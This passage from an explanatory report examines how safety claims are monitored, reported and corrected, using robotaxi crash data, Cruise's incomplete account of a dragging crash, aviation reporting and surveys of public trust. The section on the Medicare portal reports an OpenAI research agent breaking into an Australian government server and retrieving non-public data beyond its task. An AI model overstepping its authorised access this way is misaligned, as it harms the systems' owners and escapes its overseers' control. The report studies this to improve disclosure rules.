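| Somebody finds a new attack | Research papers, reports from outside testers, or a cluster of odd failures | Replace the old attack success rate, and tell customers what to do until there is a fix |
| Somebody finds a counting error | Totals that disagree with outside records, or police reports that arrive late | Show the old and new figures side by side, with the reason for the change |

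A new attack overturns only the figures from attack tests. A valid certificate still holds for the distance it covers, and the failure rate in ordinary use stays the same unless people start using the attack.

Drift is probably the hardest of these events to notice, because the model itself does not change. The road-sign model misreads far more signs at night than by day, so if a delivery company increased its night driving from 10 to 30 percent of the total, the overall failure rate would rise from 0.29 to 0.67 percent. The developer can spot the increase in night driving from the time stamp on each picture, without waiting for failures.

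If the change affects something the developer doesn't record, the developer can detect it only from the resulting failures, which can take a long time. Suppose the published rate is 3 misread signs per 1,000, and staff check 1,000 signs a month and raise an alarm at 8 or more failures. Chance alone would set off the alarm in about 1 percent of months. If the true rate doubled to 6 per 1,000, the alarm would go off in only 26 percent of months, so staff would need about four months on average to notice. If they checked 10,000 signs a month and raised the alarm at 43 or more failures, they would have a 99 percent chance of noticing in the first month, with about as few false alarms. A developer that promises to monitor its product should therefore say how large a change it would detect, and how quickly.

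A correction has to reach the people who saw the original claim, so a note in a technical appendix is not enough if the claim was in an advertisement. People often keep relying on a claim even after learning that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A correction usually works better if it explains what is true instead of only withdrawing the old claim.

### Incident reports as a means of correction

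Incident reports let outsiders correct a claim when the company does not. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and they now have five days to report the most serious ones. As IIHS explains, the regulator set up the crash database mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. It suits that purpose because a single report of a strange failure can be enough to start an investigation.

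A claim such as "95 percent fewer serious crashes" is harder to check because checking it requires a crash rate. Companies have to report crashes, but not how many miles their cars drove or whether a person was driving at the time. IIHS president David Harkey says the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

One reason is the amount of work, since the IIHS researchers had to judge 736 crashes by hand, and their study came out more than a year and a half after the last crash it covered. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it adds as many miles as that study covered, 50 million, about every three months. Robotaxis also carry expensive sensors, so a minor bump can exceed the damage threshold for a report when the same bump to an ordinary car would not. The regulator changed that threshold in 2025, so a fall in reports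 does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. Outsiders also depend on the written descriptions of crashes, and in 2025 Tesla withheld its robotaxi crash descriptions as confidential.

The rules also cover only crashes. Waymo's car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up children, but the rules did not require a report because the car hit nothing.

American aviation authorities collect more information. Airlines must report how much they fly, so anyone can calculate the number of accidents per flight. Aircraft operators must immediately tell the National Transportation Safety Board about accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody was hurt. The board investigates independently of the aviation regulator.

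Pilots, air-traffic controllers and mechanics can also report near misses and their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system began in 1976, after an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, and that airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

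Because these reports are voluntary, nobody can use them to calculate how often near misses happen, but they are useful for discovering hazards. A similar system for robotaxis could let a remote assistant report a wrong answer about a school bus, and explain why the mistake was easy to make, without relying on the employer to pass the report on.

### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging the woman about 20 feet.

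Cruise staff met several groups of officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors, reported in January 2024 that the staff had tried to show the full video, but poor internet connections interfered in some meetings. The staff relied on the video to show the dragging and did not tell the officials about it, although more than 100 employees already knew. Cruise also told journalists about the human driver and the robotaxi's hard braking, but left out the dragging. Much like the developer's answer about sedation in Kaas and Habli's example, these statements were true but misleading, because they omitted what mattered most to someone judging the software.

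California's Department of Motor Vehicles received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It also recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive resigned in November.

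A year later, in September 2024, the federal road-safety regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

Cruise's incomplete account put people at risk beyond the woman injured by the software failure. For ten days, California's regulator lacked the information it needed to judge whether Cruise's other cars might drag somebody too, and they kept driving. Both federal penalties were for the reports, not the crash. It is harder to tell how much of the company's collapse came from the concealment, because the state cited both the software failure and the incomplete account when it suspended Cruise, and General Motors attributed its decision to growing competition and the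 cost of expanding.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI model that can act on its own over many steps, broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

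The Australian government learned of this about twelve weeks later. The table divides the delay using the dates in the documents.

| Period | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | At most 54 days | Better monitoring of agents by OpenAI |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs the website (10 September) | At least 29 days | A preliminary warning from OpenAI |
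| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A better address for the email, and faster escalation within government |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving a detailed account. It now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The email concerned only the Medicare website, but Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI publicly named all four agencies in late September.

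The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, treated the breach and OpenAI's delay in disclosing it as separate problems. He complained about the delay, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). In November, he called the direct effects "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) likewise apologises for both the unauthorised access and the company's response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October and that the company conceded it had botched its response.

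The delay could have done more damage than the agent did. OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government server for at least 29 days before the people who could repair it did, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it. Early reports are often wrong, which is a reason to wait for a complete account, but a company can send a short warning first and the details later. The EU's cybersecurity rules for important services already work this way, with a warning due within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month.

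The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but called the company's later engagement constructive. It also found that the government's own procedures worked for malicious attacks but not for this new kind of incident. It recommended that the government consider compulsory safety reports with deadlines, including for misaligned behaviour. The government has since announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly".

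Deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident could discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI discovered the breach only because it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. A rule on prompt reporting therefore needs to require monitoring too, and perhaps to allow some leniency for companies that come forward quickly, as in aviation.

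### When safety statements end up in court

Companies can also face lawsuits over what they tell the public about safety. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children, and a state's attorney general sues because the chatbot has given children dangerous medical advice. The company answers that its protections for young users are the best in the industry.

That answer could be true without settling the case, because the industry's best protections may not be good enough for children. Most of AILuminate's grades have the same problem because they compare a chatbot with another system.

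Suits about misleading statements usually rely on consumer-protection law. American states generally forbid claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects whether they buy or use a product. Often the state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Courts are more tolerant of vague boasts that no reasonable person would take as fact. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer "we take safety seriously" to "our app misses 50 of 1,000 melanomas", though that choice would leave the public worse informed. But a specific claim is easy to defend if it is true and states its conditions, and a state can also sue over a misleading general impression of safety.

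Lawyers may also advise against publishing a correction. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent, but this protection may not cover a statement admitting that an earlier claim was wrong. Keeping quiet also has legal risks. Cruise, for example, paid its federal penalties for information it left out.

### Whether confidence has followed the robotaxi record

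The reduction in serious crashes that Waymo reports rose from 92 to 95 percent in the first half of 2026. If the public were following this evidence, confidence in Waymo, at least, should have risen.

Several organisations have surveyed Americans about self-driving cars. Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports on surveys by AAA, the American motoring organisation. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, describe a survey of 8,567 adults. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) covers enthusiasm for the technology, and J.D. Power, a market-research company, publishes figures on how comfortable consumers are with it.

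| Date | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | They would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle | 9% of drivers | Puma |
| January 2025 | The same | 13% of drivers | Puma |
| September 2025 | They were very or somewhat enthusiastic about driverless cars | 25% of adults | YouGov |
| February and March 2026 | They would be comfortable riding alone in one | 24.7% of adults | Batur and Pendyala |
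| 2026 | They were comfortable riding in one | Fewer than 25% of consumers | J.D. Power |

The questions in this table differ, so the figures don't establish a rise from 9 to about 25 percent in two years. Someone can be "somewhat comfortable" without being ready to say "I would trust it". Only AAA's two figures are comparable, and with 888 drivers in the 2025 survey, chance could almost account for the difference between them.

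AAA's earlier results do not follow events closely either. The share of drivers who were afraid rose from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in early 2023, months before the Cruise crash. It was 66 percent in early 2024, after the crash and the suspension, and about 60 percent by January 2025. Most of these drivers had probably never seen a robotaxi and may not have been thinking of any particular company.

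The good evidence is about Waymo, but the surveys mostly ask about self-driving cars in general, which makes it hard to call distrustful respondents wrong. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so distrust of the whole group may be sensible. Answers also depend on the use people have in mind. J.D. Power found that 54 percent had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31 percent for transporting children. This difference may have little to do with how often people think the cars crash.

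YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* concerns a single company and finds that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo declined while their willingness to consider it grew faster. Both can happen at once because YouGov's impression score is the percentage of people with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative one. Suppose 30 percent like Waymo, 10 percent dislike it and 8 percent would consider using it. If Waymo expands and becomes better known, those figures might become 32, 20 and 12 percent. The impression score would then fall from 20 to 12, even though more people would consider using Waymo.

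News coverage may have contributed. YouGov earlier found that Tesla's impression score fell from 14.2 to 8.8 amid reports of accidents involving its driver-assistance system. For Waymo, possible reasons include the investigation involving school buses and the blocked streets in San Francisco. Neither would appear in a count of serious crashes, so people could think less of Waymo and still understand its crash record correctly.

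### What the correlations cannot show

Batur and Pendyala found that experience with self-driving cars was the strongest predictor of comfort with them. Nearly 72 percent of people who had ridden in one would be comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21 percent of everyone else. Only about 7 percent of adults had taken such a ride, and because they had chosen to, they may have been more comfortable to begin with. A company therefore can't conclude from this gap that a ride wins people over.

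Self-selection could explain the whole gap. If no ride had ever changed anyone's mind, the survey's figures would mean that about 20 percent of comfortable people and just under 3 percent of uncomfortable people had tried a self-driving car. That is quite plausible, since nervous people avoid robotaxis. Riding probably does reassure some people, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

Comparisons between cities have a similar weakness. In 2024 J.D. Power reported confidence of 34 percent among people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had not ridden in one, compared with 20 percent among the general population without robotaxi experience. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* also reports more acceptance in cities where Waymo operates. Seeing the cars every day may be the reason, but companies may also choose to launch in places that already welcome new technology.

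Three in four respondents in the 2026 survey wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and the same share wanted to be able to take control of the car if something went wrong. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were just as likely to want these things as those who had not, so a city should not treat riders' comfort as a reason to reduce oversight.

Publishing better evidence may not change attitudes much by itself. Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* describes a survey of 323 American adults. People who knew more about the vehicles saw them as less risky only to the extent that they also trusted them more. In statistical terms, trust mediated the relationship between knowledge and perceived risk.

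The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot establish whether knowledge, trust or perceived risk came first. Knowledge may build trust, which then makes the risk seem smaller, or people who already think the cars are safe may trust them more and read more about them. The researchers also described fully autonomous vehicles as not yet on the market, so respondents had hardly any crash record to learn about. The lead researcher, Kathryn Robinson-Tay, recommends explaining both benefits and risks to increase knowledge and trust. That makes sense for a good product, but people should trust a bad product less after an honest account of it.

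An experiment could separate these explanations. Before a robotaxi service opens in a new city, researchers could randomly offer residents a free ride, a plain summary of each company's crash record, or neither. They could then ask everyone how much they trust two companies, one with a long and good record and one that publishes no mileage. If the summary improves people's judgement, those who read it should favour the first company more strongly than other residents do. If a ride merely makes people comfortable, those who took one should trust both companies more.
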